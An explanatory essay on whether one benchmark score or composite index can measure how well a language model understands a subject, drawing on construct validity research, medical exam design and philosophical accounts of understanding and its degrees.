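# Can a single score measure how well an AI model understands a subject?

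## What does it mean to give a model's understanding one score?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject. The people who build, buy and regulate these models mostly compare them using benchmarks. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the answers by a fixed rule, usually as the percentage that are correct. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark from 2020, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy and law. Leaderboards collect benchmark scores for many models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studies a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis, which shows each model's separate benchmark scores beside a single aggregate index. Zhu notes that such rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise.

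People usually take a model's score for more than a count of right answers. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers tend to report a good result on a mathematics benchmark as if it were an ability to reason mathematically. They do this because hardly anyone cares about the benchmark itself, and people want to know whether the model can do their taxes or teach their children mathematics. It is easy to make the same leap with "understanding", which is harder to define because philosophers disagree about what it is, and several of them hold that it has more than one dimension.

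### From one question to "this model understands medicine"

Medicine is a convenient example because its examiners have written down how they work. The US National Board of Medical Examiners' *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) contains a sample question about a 32-year-old man whose limbs have grown weaker over four days. He had a respiratory infection ten days ago, and he has normal sensation but no tendon reflexes. The candidate chooses among five diagnoses, and the right one is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves. Suppose a model picks it and gets a point.

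Counting that point as understanding assumes that the model got it through medical knowledge. The guide lists ways to get points without such knowledge. In one flawed question, a patient describes the world as "unreal", and the right answer, "derealization", is the only option with "real" in it. A model may also get the point because the question and its answer were in its training text, an advantage few candidates have. Models can also lose points for reasons unrelated to medicine, such as putting a correct diagnosis in the wrong output format.

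Next, someone adds up the points and divides by the number of questions. This assumes that the questions are a fair sample of medicine and that each is worth the same. A test of general practice with only heart questions would be a poor basis for judging the whole field, and according to NBME, a written test typically needs at least 100 questions before its score is reproducible. Sampling can also go wrong in less obvious ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a score on it predicts little about performance on problems with larger numbers.

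Suppose a developer averages three medical benchmarks, one each for exam questions, summaries of patient records and drug interactions. The result is a composite index, a single number computed from several benchmark scores. The developer is assuming that the three scores belong on one scale and matter equally, so a point gained on one makes up for a point lost on another. A model that gains ten points on exam questions and loses ten on spotting dangerous drug combinations would have the same index as before.

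The last step is to announce that the model understands medicine. This assumes that the index tracks understanding rather than recall or exam technique, which no arithmetic can establish. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya reports computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. Claims about what a test measures can also broaden over time, even if the test stays the same. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that MMLU's makers set out to measure the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining, its first and largest round of training. The makers of a successor benchmark later listed MMLU among tests of "general intelligence", a claim MMLU's makers had never made.

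### Constructs and validity

Psychologists faced the problem of that last step long before language models existed. AI researchers now borrow the vocabulary for it from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In the claim about medicine, the construct is understanding of the subject, and the test-taker is a model.

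Some uses of a test don't require a claim about which underlying trait, or construct, it measures. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle only needs the scores to predict who will do the job well, and one correlation shows whether they do. Cronbach and Meehl contrast this with a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. Once somebody says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations are possible (perhaps it measures academic ambition), and the only way to choose between them is to gather more evidence: whether friends rate high scorers as tense, whether psychiatric patients with anxiety score higher than other people, and whether the scores are unrelated to things that should be irrelevant, like social class.

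Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct its users say it measures. It depends on how the score is interpreted, so the same test can be valid for a narrow claim and invalid for a broader one. Bean and colleagues use the example of GSM8K, a benchmark intended to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of grade-school word problems, and a response is scored as correct if it exactly matches the right answer. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but are more reserved about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

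Sometimes a benchmark seems to measure something other than what it is meant to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

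The best available count of how often benchmark makers check for this is the review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model screened those down to 522, and 29 specialists then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the article's conclusions.

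Of the 445 articles, 53.4% offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs counted as evidence, so nearly half of the articles did not offer even that. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Such checks matter because, on a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of almost three percentage points if the questions are independent draws, so a rival model's score of 83% may be higher only by chance.

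These figures are approximate, because two people reviewed only 46 of the articles and their agreement was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024, well before the newest tests on current leaderboards. It covers only what authors wrote down. A benchmark may measure the right thing even if its authors never argued for its validity, but its users then have no stated reason to think so.

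Of the articles in the review, 61.2% defined what they were measuring as a composite of several abilities. In such cases, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each ability separately, though they grant that a combination of measures can be useful where no single one is adequate.

### Why the same exam tells more about a person

When a medical student and a model get the same mark on the same exam, the mark supports a wider conclusion about the student, because examiners build exams around the ways people fail. The NBME tells its question writers to make the wrong options plausible enough to attract candidates who do not know the answer. Afterwards, examiners check whether this worked by comparing the answers of the highest and lowest scorers on the whole test. In one example from the NBME's guide, 90% of the top quarter and 60% of the bottom quarter chose the right answer, which is a good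 result, but almost nobody chose two of the wrong options, so the guide suggests rewriting them. If weak candidates get a question right more often than strong ones, examiners send it back to an expert. The remaining questions are ones that people without the knowledge tend to get wrong.

The examiners base this filtering on human candidates' answers, so it is suited to the ways people fail. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that it works because people misunderstand a concept in few and regular ways. A model that misunderstands in some other way can pass. Some makers of AI benchmarks also filter against the shortcuts that models take. Ananya reports that WinoGrande, a test of common sense, came with an algorithm that can remove sentences in which misleading word associations give the answer away.

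Sühr and colleagues put the general point in terms of measurement invariance, a property from test theory that they want tests to have. A test is invariant when F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where F is the probability distribution of the test-taker's answers X, ξ is the amount of the attribute the test-taker has, and g is the group the test-taker belongs to. This means that once the amount of the attribute is fixed, group membership gives no further information about the answers. Without invariance, equal scores in two groups need not mean equal amounts of the attribute.

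Sühr and colleagues' clearest example comes from personality tests. On a common questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, average human scores lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. Some questions are scored in reverse, so a model that gives the same reply to every question also scores near the middle and looks like an ordinary person, though the match is no evidence about its personality. Anyone who wants to read a model's mark on a medical exam the way they read a student's needs to test whether that exam has a similar problem. The researchers have the same worry about comparing models, because developers train on different data, some of which resembles the tests.

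A model's exam mark is still decent evidence of how it would do on more questions of the same kind. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. Sühr and colleagues grant that rankings can be more stable than scores. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, the models' accuracies changed but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues add that this stability depends on the models having had the same training data, which rival commercial models do not. But it is doubtful whether an exam mark also shows that a model can do everything else a doctor with the same mark could do.

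### Three claims about one number

People debating single scores often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that understanding a subject is one thing that a model can have more or less of. The second is that one number predicts most of a model's results on different tests. The third is that one number is enough for a given decision.

The claim about nature does not follow from the statistical one. To see why, suppose five models take two tests in thermodynamics. One test covers facts and formulas. The other consists of counterfactual questions, which are about what would happen if some condition were different, such as how a refrigerator would behave if its coolant boiled at a higher temperature.

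| Model | Recall | Counterfactual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| E | 90 | 20 | 55 |

For models A to D, the recall score is always five points above the average and the counterfactual score is five points below it. An analyst with only these four models would find a perfect correlation between the two scores and might conclude that the tests measure one ability. A developer then trains model E on many past exam papers. Its average of 55 predicts a recall score of 60 and a counterfactual score of 50, but the actual scores are 90 and 20. The two abilities were already separable, but no developer of the first four models had raised one without the other.

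On the leaderboard that Zhu analysed, a single latent variable (a quantity inferred from the pattern of scores) accounts for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, which supports the statistical case for a single score. But that variable also tracks the models' release dates, and Kearns found in an older collection of results that the dominant variable seemed to be a stand-in for model size. Larger and newer models got better at most things at once. That may explain the strong correlations between benchmarks, and it would produce them whether understanding is one ability or several.

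Weak correlations between tests would not show that a single score is inadequate either, because the method of testing also affects the scores. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

The practical claim can hold even when the other two fail. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to rate a newborn's condition by adding up five signs, including pulse and breathing. The signs need not correlate with one another, and nobody supposes that they are one thing. The sum is useful because it helps decide whether the baby needs help now. Similarly, a company can reasonably use an index to cut a list of twenty models to five for closer trials. But a hospital that wants warnings about drug interactions has no good reason to rely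 on the medical index imagined above, because that index can stay the same while a model gets worse at giving those warnings.

All three claims also change depending on whether the score covers one subject or all abilities, and an objection to the broad score may not apply to the narrow one. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If a model gains ten percentage points in law and loses fifty in chemistry, its plain average over all questions rises, because it gets about 176 more law questions right and 152 fewer chemistry questions. This is a serious fault in a measure of general ability, and separate scores for law and chemistry would fix it. Separate scores would not fix the problem in the thermodynamics table, which occurs within a single subject. The statistics from Zhu and Kearns come from collections of tests that span many abilities, so they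 don't show whether, within medicine alone, a model's recall of the facts and its grasp of why they hold rise and fall together.

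## What is understanding, and does it take more than one form?

People have long distinguished between knowing a fact and grasping why it is true, but philosophers have studied the second closely for only about 25 years, according to Höhl in *Scientific Understanding*. Some scholars now translate *epistēmē*, the Greek word usually rendered as "knowledge", as "understanding", because having it in Plato's sense meant grasping things systematically and not just knowing many truths. Höhl also mentions a friend in education research whose impression is that educators want to measure whether pupils have understood their lessons but have no clear idea of what they are measuring.

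### Knowing that, knowing why and understanding why

Höhl knows that she has blond hair because she can see it. She could know this without knowing anything about genetics or her parents' hair. To understand why she is blond, she would have to connect that fact to other facts.

Knowing what caused an event may not be enough to understand why it happened. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues this with a well-known example, which Grimm retells with his own family in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. They come home to find that their house has burned down, and the young son asks the fire chief why. The chief says that it was faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause, because a reliable expert has told him. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard says that he doesn't understand why his house burned down. On a test that covered only the cause of the fire,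 the boy would score as well as an electrician.

Another philosopher, Alison Hills, gives an example about reasons instead of causes. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, and that somebody believes this only because a trustworthy authority said so. This person may have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions.

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, writes the difference in the notation of formal logic. Let φ be a fact, let t : φ mean that t explains φ, and let Kᵢ mean "person i knows that". Then:

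- Person i knows why φ if ∃t Kᵢ(t : φ), which means that there is some explanation t that the person knows to explain φ.
- Person i understands why φ, in the ordinary sense, if ∃t₁∃t₂ Kᵢ(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)). This adds a second explanation, t₂, of why the first one explains the fact.

In the fire example, t₁ is the faulty wiring, and t₂ might be that a damaged wire can get hot enough to ignite the wood around it. The boy has t₁ but lacks t₂.

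This is a neat way to put the gap, but it's doubtful that a second explanation always closes it. The chief could have told the boy about hot wires too, and the boy could have memorised that with no more comprehension than before. Grimm discusses a similar problem in arithmetic. Someone who trusts a calculator can know that 207 + 86 = 293. If a friend then tells them that this is a necessary truth, they know one more thing, but they still haven't seen for themselves that the sum couldn't be anything else. Grimm thinks that causes work in the same way. To understand an effect, a person has to see how it depends on its cause, including what would change if the cause changed, and accepting more statements does not amount to seeing this. He uses the point to defend the traditional view that understanding is knowledge of causes, as long as "knowledge" means this kind of seeing. (He also suspects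 that the boy may not understand the chief's sentence well enough to believe it, in which case he doesn't know the cause either.)

The problem is worse for language models than for children, because the models' training text is full of explanations, and of explanations of those explanations. A model that produces t₂ on request may be reciting it, as the boy could if he had a better memory.

These examples all concern understanding-why, which is about a single fact. Philosophers contrast it with objectual understanding, which is about a whole subject matter. The two take different grammatical forms, as in "Susan understands why the sky is blue" and "Niels understands quantum mechanics." It's easy to have some understanding-why without much objectual understanding. A cook may understand why food cooks faster in a pressure cooker (water boils at a higher temperature under pressure) and know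 little else about thermodynamics. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding thermodynamics is anything more than understanding a great many such facts.

### Grasping a correct explanation

The simplest account, from Strevens's *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), is that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. This requires grasping both that the facts in the explanation are true and that they are related in the way the explanation requires, for example that they logically entail the thing explained.

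Strevens illustrates the second part with a student of astronomy. Suppose, for simplicity, that Newton's theory of gravity is correct. The student knows Newton's laws, and knows from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but can't see how. Strevens says this student does not understand Kepler's laws.

Strevens's best argument for requiring a correct explanation is about creationists who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every step of their story and feel sure that they understand, but hardly anyone else would agree, and the obvious reason is that the story is false. This requirement seems to be a problem for science, because many useful models are also literally false. The standard model of a gas, for example, leaves out the long-range forces between molecules. Strevens replies that this omission, read properly,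 means only that the forces make no difference to the behaviour the model explains, which is true.

In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa starts from the same idea but asks for more than one explanation. For example, the sky is blue because of blue light's short wavelength, the way air molecules scatter it in all directions, and the mix of light the sun gives off. Khalifa calls the set of all correct explanations of a fact, together with the relations between them, its explanatory nexus. The relations matter because two people may both know that A and B explain C, while only one knows whether A works through B or independently of it. Khalifa thinks this person understands C better. He also requires that each explanation cite something that makes a difference to the fact. The wavelength of blue light qualifies because the sky would be another colour if it were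 longer.

The weak point of both accounts is the word "grasp". Khalifa himself warns that defining understanding as grasping would "swap out an enigma for a mystery", and he explains grasping in terms of scientific knowledge. Strevens thinks that knowledge is not enough. A person can know that water is H₂O while "H₂O" is only a label to them, and such a person cannot understand water's chemical properties. In 2013 Strevens left the nature of grasping open and called it perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), he argues that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it.

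An examiner who accepted these accounts would ask for explanations and mark them for correctness, but would also check whether the candidate sees how the steps fit together. One way is to give the candidate an explanation with a faulty step and ask where the error is. Another, closer to Khalifa's account, is to ask whether one cause produces its effect through another. Strevens's later view suggests showing the candidate unfamiliar cases and asking which are instances of, say, resonance.

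A written answer can also make someone's understanding look worse than it is. Strevens considers a person who has played with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and has come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Strevens counts them as grasping the explanation even if they cannot put it into words.

### Being able to use what one knows

Other philosophers think understanding should be defined by what a person can do. Hills says that someone who understands why something is so has control over the relationship between the fact and its reason. They can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect. They can also do these things in similar cases.

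This account is attractive because it lets us state exactly what is missing in the fire and meat examples without relying on the metaphor of grasping. It also comes close to specifying a test, in which an examiner takes a fact the candidate can explain, changes the case slightly, and asks again. Someone who has only memorised the explanation should start to fail as the cases move away from the original.

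Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that abilities such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions are part of understanding-why. But she objects to the further claim that understanding is therefore a kind of know-how, like the ability to ride a bicycle. She argues that anyone who knows an ordinary fact already has cognitive abilities of this kind. If she is right, an examiner cannot separate understanding from knowledge just by replacing factual questions with tasks.

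In *Scientific understanding* (2015), the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand phenomena when they can use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory does not have to be true, but it has to be intelligible to them, meaning that it has qualities they value because these help them build models. His main reason is that this fits what scientists do, as they often gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models.

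De Regt proposes checking whether a theory is intelligible to someone by asking whether they can recognise, in broad terms, what it implies without doing an exact calculation. A physicist who finds the theory of gases intelligible can say straight away that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. This suggests a test without numbers, in which the candidate has to predict the direction of a change and say roughly why it happens.

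Intelligibility also depends on context, since scientists with different skills value different qualities in a theory. Reviewing de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer notes the worry that the account relies so heavily on "context" that it explains little, but credits de Regt with answering it through the more specific check just described. The harder problem, given the Grand Canyon example, is that a false theory can be perfectly intelligible to the people who use it, yet it is strange to say that they understand the world through it.

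Both Hills and de Regt have to answer Strevens's argument against demanding too much skill. He says that many people understand the tides because they see how the moon's gravity produces them once somebody explains it, though they could never have worked out the explanation from gravitational physics. He concludes that the ability to construct an explanation is strong evidence of understanding but not a requirement for it. This matters for testing because a test that samples such abilities measures understanding directly if understanding consists of them. If they are only evidence, a candidate might show the abilities without understanding the subject, which is the kind of problem Cronbach and Meehl's methods were meant to address.

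The most general account of this sort is by Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*. Wilkenfeld starts from two observations. Understanding something is connected with being able to manipulate it, but understanding is also mental, so the manipulation only has to take place in the mind. He concludes that to understand a thing is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. This covers facts and events, and also people and works of art, which do not come with scientific explanations. It also suits the person with the orrery, who can run the planets forwards and backwards in their head even if they can't describe what happens. (In later work Wilkenfeld ties understanding to compression.)

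The word "useful" is a difficulty for Wilkenfeld's account. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe could manipulate their model well enough to predict where a planet would appear, but whether they understood the planets' motion seems to depend on something other than the model's usefulness. The test that follows from the account is to change a condition and ask for the result, as a counterfactual question does. Correct answers are only indirect evidence of understanding, because the account is about the representation that produces them.

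### Seeing how a subject hangs together

Jonathan Kvanvig and Catherine Elgin are more interested in objectual understanding. For Kvanvig, whose 2003 book revived the topic, this means grasping the explanatory and other connections within a large body of information. He imagines a person who can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America, but who learned it all from a book that was accurate only by luck. Many philosophers would say that she lacks knowledge, because knowledge can't depend on that sort of luck. Kvanvig thinks that she still understands the subject, because what matters is how she connects the information, not where she got it.

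Elgin agrees that understanding belongs to a whole body of information, but she tolerates more error than Kvanvig, who permits mistakes only about minor matters. Her example is a child who has learned that humans descended from apes. This is not quite right, because humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor. The child's view is still an advance on having no idea of evolution, and Elgin wants to be able to say so.

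The argument for treating this as a separate kind of understanding is that a subject has a structure that can't be found by looking at its facts one at a time. A doctor who can explain each symptom of a disease, but contradicts herself when she moves from its symptoms to its treatment, does not understand the disease well. A test would therefore ask many related questions and score whether each answer is correct and whether the answers agree with one another. Kvanvig's example also shows that a candidate could pass such a test without understanding the subject, by memorising enough correct answers about the Comanche.

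Khalifa rejects the separation, arguing that understanding-why already captures everything of philosophical importance in objectual understanding and that the second term is only a convenience. Strevens makes the related point that to understand why something happens, a person must grasp, among other things, how the parts of the explanation fit together, which is a property of the whole explanation.

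### Rivals, or descriptions of different things?

We can test whether these accounts compete by applying them to the same cases and seeing whether they disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* treats at least some of them as alternatives, and compares accounts based on explanation with accounts based on manipulating representations. The table applies three of the definitions to cases from this literature. Phlogiston is a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

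| Does this person understand why? | Strevens: correct explanation | Hills: cluster of abilities | De Regt: intelligible theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire | No | No | No |
| A reader who can follow an explanation of the tides but could not construct one | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| A chemist who explained burning by phlogiston | No | No | Possibly |

All three accounts agree about the boy, the simplest case of repeating a reason without understanding it, but they disagree about the reader and the chemist. On this reading, the accounts are rivals because they are all about understanding why something happens, and at most one of them can be right about those two cases.

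The case for the other reading is that "understand" sometimes needs two meanings for ordinary statements to be true. Historians of chemistry can understand phlogiston theory well, but it would be odd to say that the chemists who believed it understood combustion. Strevens explains this by distinguishing understanding why a phenomenon occurs from understanding with a theory, which he uses to mean being able to explain things with the theory, whether or not it is true. He needs the same distinction for general relativity. If it is fundamental, no deeper law explains it and nobody understands why it is true, but physicists still understand it in the sense that they can explain a great deal with it. Strevens adds a third sense, understanding that something is so, which the other two depend on.

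Khalifa's own list is longer. Besides understanding-why, it includes understanding a language, what a phrase means, how to play the trumpet, who or where somebody is, and that something is the case. A single theory or exam is unlikely to cover all of these.

Strevens's distinction settles only part of the dispute. Much of what de Regt says is plausible as a description of understanding a theory, and read that way it does not conflict with Strevens's account of understanding a phenomenon. But Hills and Strevens are both talking about understanding-why, and they cannot both be right about the reader who follows the explanation of the tides. Khalifa and Kvanvig also disagree about whether objectual understanding is a separate thing. So the philosophical literature contains more than one concept of understanding, and more than one theory of some of those concepts.

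Although the concepts differ, the abilities they describe mostly go together in people. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that when a person can explain something well, others reasonably presume that the person can also predict it, diagnose what has gone wrong with it and say what would happen if conditions changed. Failure at one counts against the rest, which is why people say that if you can't explain something, you don't really understand it. An examiner of human students can set aside the question of what understanding is, because on most accounts of it, the same students will pass. To do the same with language models, an examiner would need evidence that these abilities also go together in models.

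### Does the concept apply to language models?

Queloz and Beckmann describe three camps in the debate over whether words like "understanding" apply to language models. The first, which includes the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, uses such words without reservation. The second, which includes the linguists Emily Bender and Noam Chomsky, thinks these words mislead and prefers to describe the models in statistical terms, as systems that multiply matrices and match patterns in text. The third thinks the question is a distraction because only the quality of a model's outputs matters. Queloz and Beckmann remark that more people act on this third view than defend it in print.

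Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer surveyed the dispute in 2023, in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They suggested that a yes or no may be the wrong kind of answer, because there may be different modes of understanding, each with its own strengths. They expected large statistical models to do well on problems that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do well where little is known but the causal mechanisms are strong. Strevens and Khalifa distinguish kinds of understanding mainly by what a person understands, whether a fact, a theory or a language. Mitchell and Krakauer's modes are instead different ways of understanding the same thing, so a model and a doctor might both understand a disease and yet fail on different patients.

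Queloz and Beckmann direct their main argument against the second and third camps. They imagine a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's unexpected diagnosis of a puzzling case. A complete mathematical description of the model would not help her, because it would be equally accurate whether the diagnosis was right or absurd. Calling the model a pattern-matcher would not help either. Some patterns track the causes of a disease and others are coincidences in the wording of medical texts, so she needs to know which kind the model has matched.

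She might look at the model's record instead. Suppose it scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. Two models could both have that score while one of them relied heavily on shortcuts, and she could not tell from the score which one did. She could ask how often the model has been right about similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she wanted the model to identify.

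According to Queloz and Beckmann, she needs to know something about the process that produced the answer, and every useful question about that process is one that philosophers have already asked about understanding. If she asks whether the model's answer would change if the causes of the disease changed, her question is close to the one asked by Grimm and other defenders of causal accounts. If she asks whether the model could handle a new variant of the case, she is applying Hills's standard. If she asks whether the diagnosis fits with the model's description of the disease's course and treatment, she is asking Kvanvig's and Elgin's question. Even if she never uses the word "understanding", she will have brought back the concept under another name. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument.

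This is a strong argument that the question matters in unusual cases, but a weaker one for routine cases. Doctors rely on a blood test without asking whether it understands anything, because laboratories have established for which patients it is accurate. People might come to trust a model that only sorted one type of scan from one type of patient for the same reason. Queloz and Beckmann would presumably reply that people consult general-purpose models precisely when no such record of accuracy exists.

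Defenders of statistical vocabulary could also accept every distinction that the doctor draws and still reject the word "understanding" because it has unwanted implications. Queloz and Beckmann agree with much of this. They think the ordinary concept is unfit for language models as it stands, because it assumes that a system's various abilities all come from one source. They want to keep the concept but revise it to refer to reliable mechanisms inside a model. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to revise the word or stop using it.

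The doctor's questions also have separate answers. A model could give a diagnosis consistent with everything else it says about the disease and still not change its answer when the causes change. If the reintroduction argument works, it shows that the doctor needs several distinctions that people usually group under "understanding", but not that one property underlies them all or that a single number could measure how much of it a model has.

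## Can degrees of understanding be placed on one scale?

A medical student understands diabetes better than most patients do, and a specialist understands it better than the student. Hardly anyone in the philosophical debate denies that understanding comes in degrees like this. But a single score also assumes that for any two people or models, either one understands the subject better or they understand it equally well. Any two heights can be compared this way, but understanding might not be, because one student may know more facts while another makes better use of fewer.

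### Distance from complete understanding

The best philosophical case for a single scale is in Kelp's *Understanding Phenomena* (2015). Kelp thinks other philosophers went wrong by looking first for the minimum that counts as understanding, because they tended to set it too high. One of his examples is Galileo's thought experiment about a heavy weight tied to a light one. If heavier things fell faster, the light weight should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy weight alone because together they weigh more. Someone who sees this contradiction understands why acceleration under gravity does not depend on mass, but according to Kelp they have not learned an explanation of it. So he starts by asking what it would take to understand something as well as possible.

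For Kelp, a person with maximal understanding of a phenomenon would know everything there is to know about it, including its place among other phenomena. Their knowledge would also be fully connected, meaning that they would believe each thing because of the other things that support or explain it. Kelp then defines degrees of understanding by how close someone comes to this maximum.

Kelp's view explains why a person who makes up a detailed story about how elephants evolved gains no understanding, since she gains no knowledge. It also explains why a student who already knows the correct explanation of something understands it better after learning why a rival explanation fails. The view also covers cases where we simply say that somebody understands, without specifying a degree. The context sets a task, which for small children might be a few easy multiple-choice questions. The person understands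 if they are close enough to the maximum to succeed at the task, assuming they have the other skills it requires.

All of this depends on "distance", which Kelp does not define. He writes in a footnote that it is tempting to treat the amount someone knows as the breadth of their understanding and the connections as its depth, but he does not develop the idea. He defends this by saying that his rivals have no detailed account of degrees either. That is a fair reply to them, but a scale still requires a formula.

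One of Kelp's own examples is small enough to show the problem. A chemist puts a drop of something on blue litmus paper, and the paper turns red. There are four facts to know:

1. The drop turned the paper red.
2. Acids, and only acids, do this to blue litmus paper.
3. The drop was acid.
4. The paper turned red because the drop was acid.

There are also two connections to make. The third fact follows from the first two, and the fourth depends on seeing that the third explains the first. Suppose Ruth has heard all four facts from different people without connecting any of them. Ben knows only the first three, but he worked out the third from the first two. Ruth lacks two connections, while Ben lacks one fact and one connection. If missing facts and connections count equally, both are two steps from the maximum. If a missing connection counts double, Ruth is four steps away and Ben is three,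 so Ben understands better. If a missing fact counts double, Ruth is two steps away and Ben is three, so Ruth understands better. They could agree on what the maximum is and still disagree about which of them is nearer to it.

For larger subjects, even counting the facts is unreliable. The full account of the Earth would include every truth about its size, composition and place in the solar system. That list may have no end, and anyone can turn one fact into two by rewording it.

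Kelp's use of tasks causes another difficulty, because two people may each succeed at a task the other can't do. One doctor may know a great deal about how a disease develops and little about the drugs for it, while a colleague knows the reverse. The first can predict the patient's decline and the second can choose the treatment. If distance from full knowledge alone decided who understands, the doctor who was closer to it could do both. Kelp seems to allow for more than distance, because he writes in another footnote that success depends on the degree "and way" in which someone approximates full knowledge.

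### More than one way to be better

Other philosophers accept from the start that understanding improves in several respects. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *MUDdy understanding*, argues for at least two, which he takes to be independent. One is accuracy, or how closely a person's picture of something resembles the thing itself. The other is intelligibility, which he defines more broadly than de Regt does, as whatever the picture enables the person to do or infer. (The "MUD" in the title stands for "multiple understanding dimensions".)

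Wilkenfeld returns to the Earth-centred astronomers to argue that accuracy should count. Copernicus's sun-centred system was at first worse than theirs at predicting where a planet would appear. If usefulness were all that mattered, the Earth-centred astronomers would have understood the planets' motion better than the Copernicans. De Regt and his co-author Victor Gijsbers accept this conclusion, but Wilkenfeld finds it hard to believe because the Copernicans were right that the planets go round the sun.

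His case for counting use involves termites, which can clear wood chips from a patch of ground by following a simple rule. Each termite wanders until it meets a chip, then picks it up if it is carrying nothing and drops its own if it is carrying one. A reader can know the rule and know that the ground ends up clear, but a researcher who has also run a simulation and watched the rule produce that result seems to understand the process better.

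Another of Wilkenfeld's arguments counts against using Kelp's maximum as a measuring point. Kelp imagines a being that knows everything but cannot draw inferences, and says that it understands everything. Even if he is right, abilities such as inference might still improve understanding at lower levels. Wilkenfeld compares this with wealth. Someone who owned every object and all the land and money in the world would be as rich as possible without stock options, but stock options can make everyone else richer. So the distance from the maximum might depend on things that are not in the description of the maximum.

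Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, adds a third criterion. On his account, a person understands a subject through a theory they accept. How well they understand it depends on how well they grasp the theory (that is, can use it), how well the theory fits the facts, and how good their reasons are for accepting it. He supports each criterion with a pair of people who differ only in that respect. In one pair, two climate scientists use the same model and have equally good reasons for trusting it, but only one can tell, without running it, how its results would change if part of it were different. Baumberger says this scientist understands climate change better. In another pair, both are equally skilled with the model, but one mostly takes colleagues' word that it has passed its tests, while the other can judge this for herself.

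Outside such examples, other things are often not equal. A climate model that simulates clouds in detail fits the facts better than older models that used a rough formula, but it may be too complicated for anybody to follow or too slow for the available computers. If it includes processes that scientists have seldom observed, they may also have weaker reasons for trusting it. Since a gain on one criterion often brings a loss on another, we should expect many comparisons in which each side is better on some criterion.

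Neither philosopher offers a formula for those pairs. Wilkenfeld says that context determines how much we care about each criterion. He admits that this doesn't show how the criteria trade off objectively, but adds that a quantity may exist even if we can't measure it. Baumberger expects the weighing to remain a matter of judgement. When a reviewer asked him about a person who does better than another on one criterion but worse on a second, he suggested using people's intuitive verdicts on some cases to set the weights for a given context, and their verdicts on other cases to check those weights. This could work where people's verdicts agree, but a formula is least needed in those cases.

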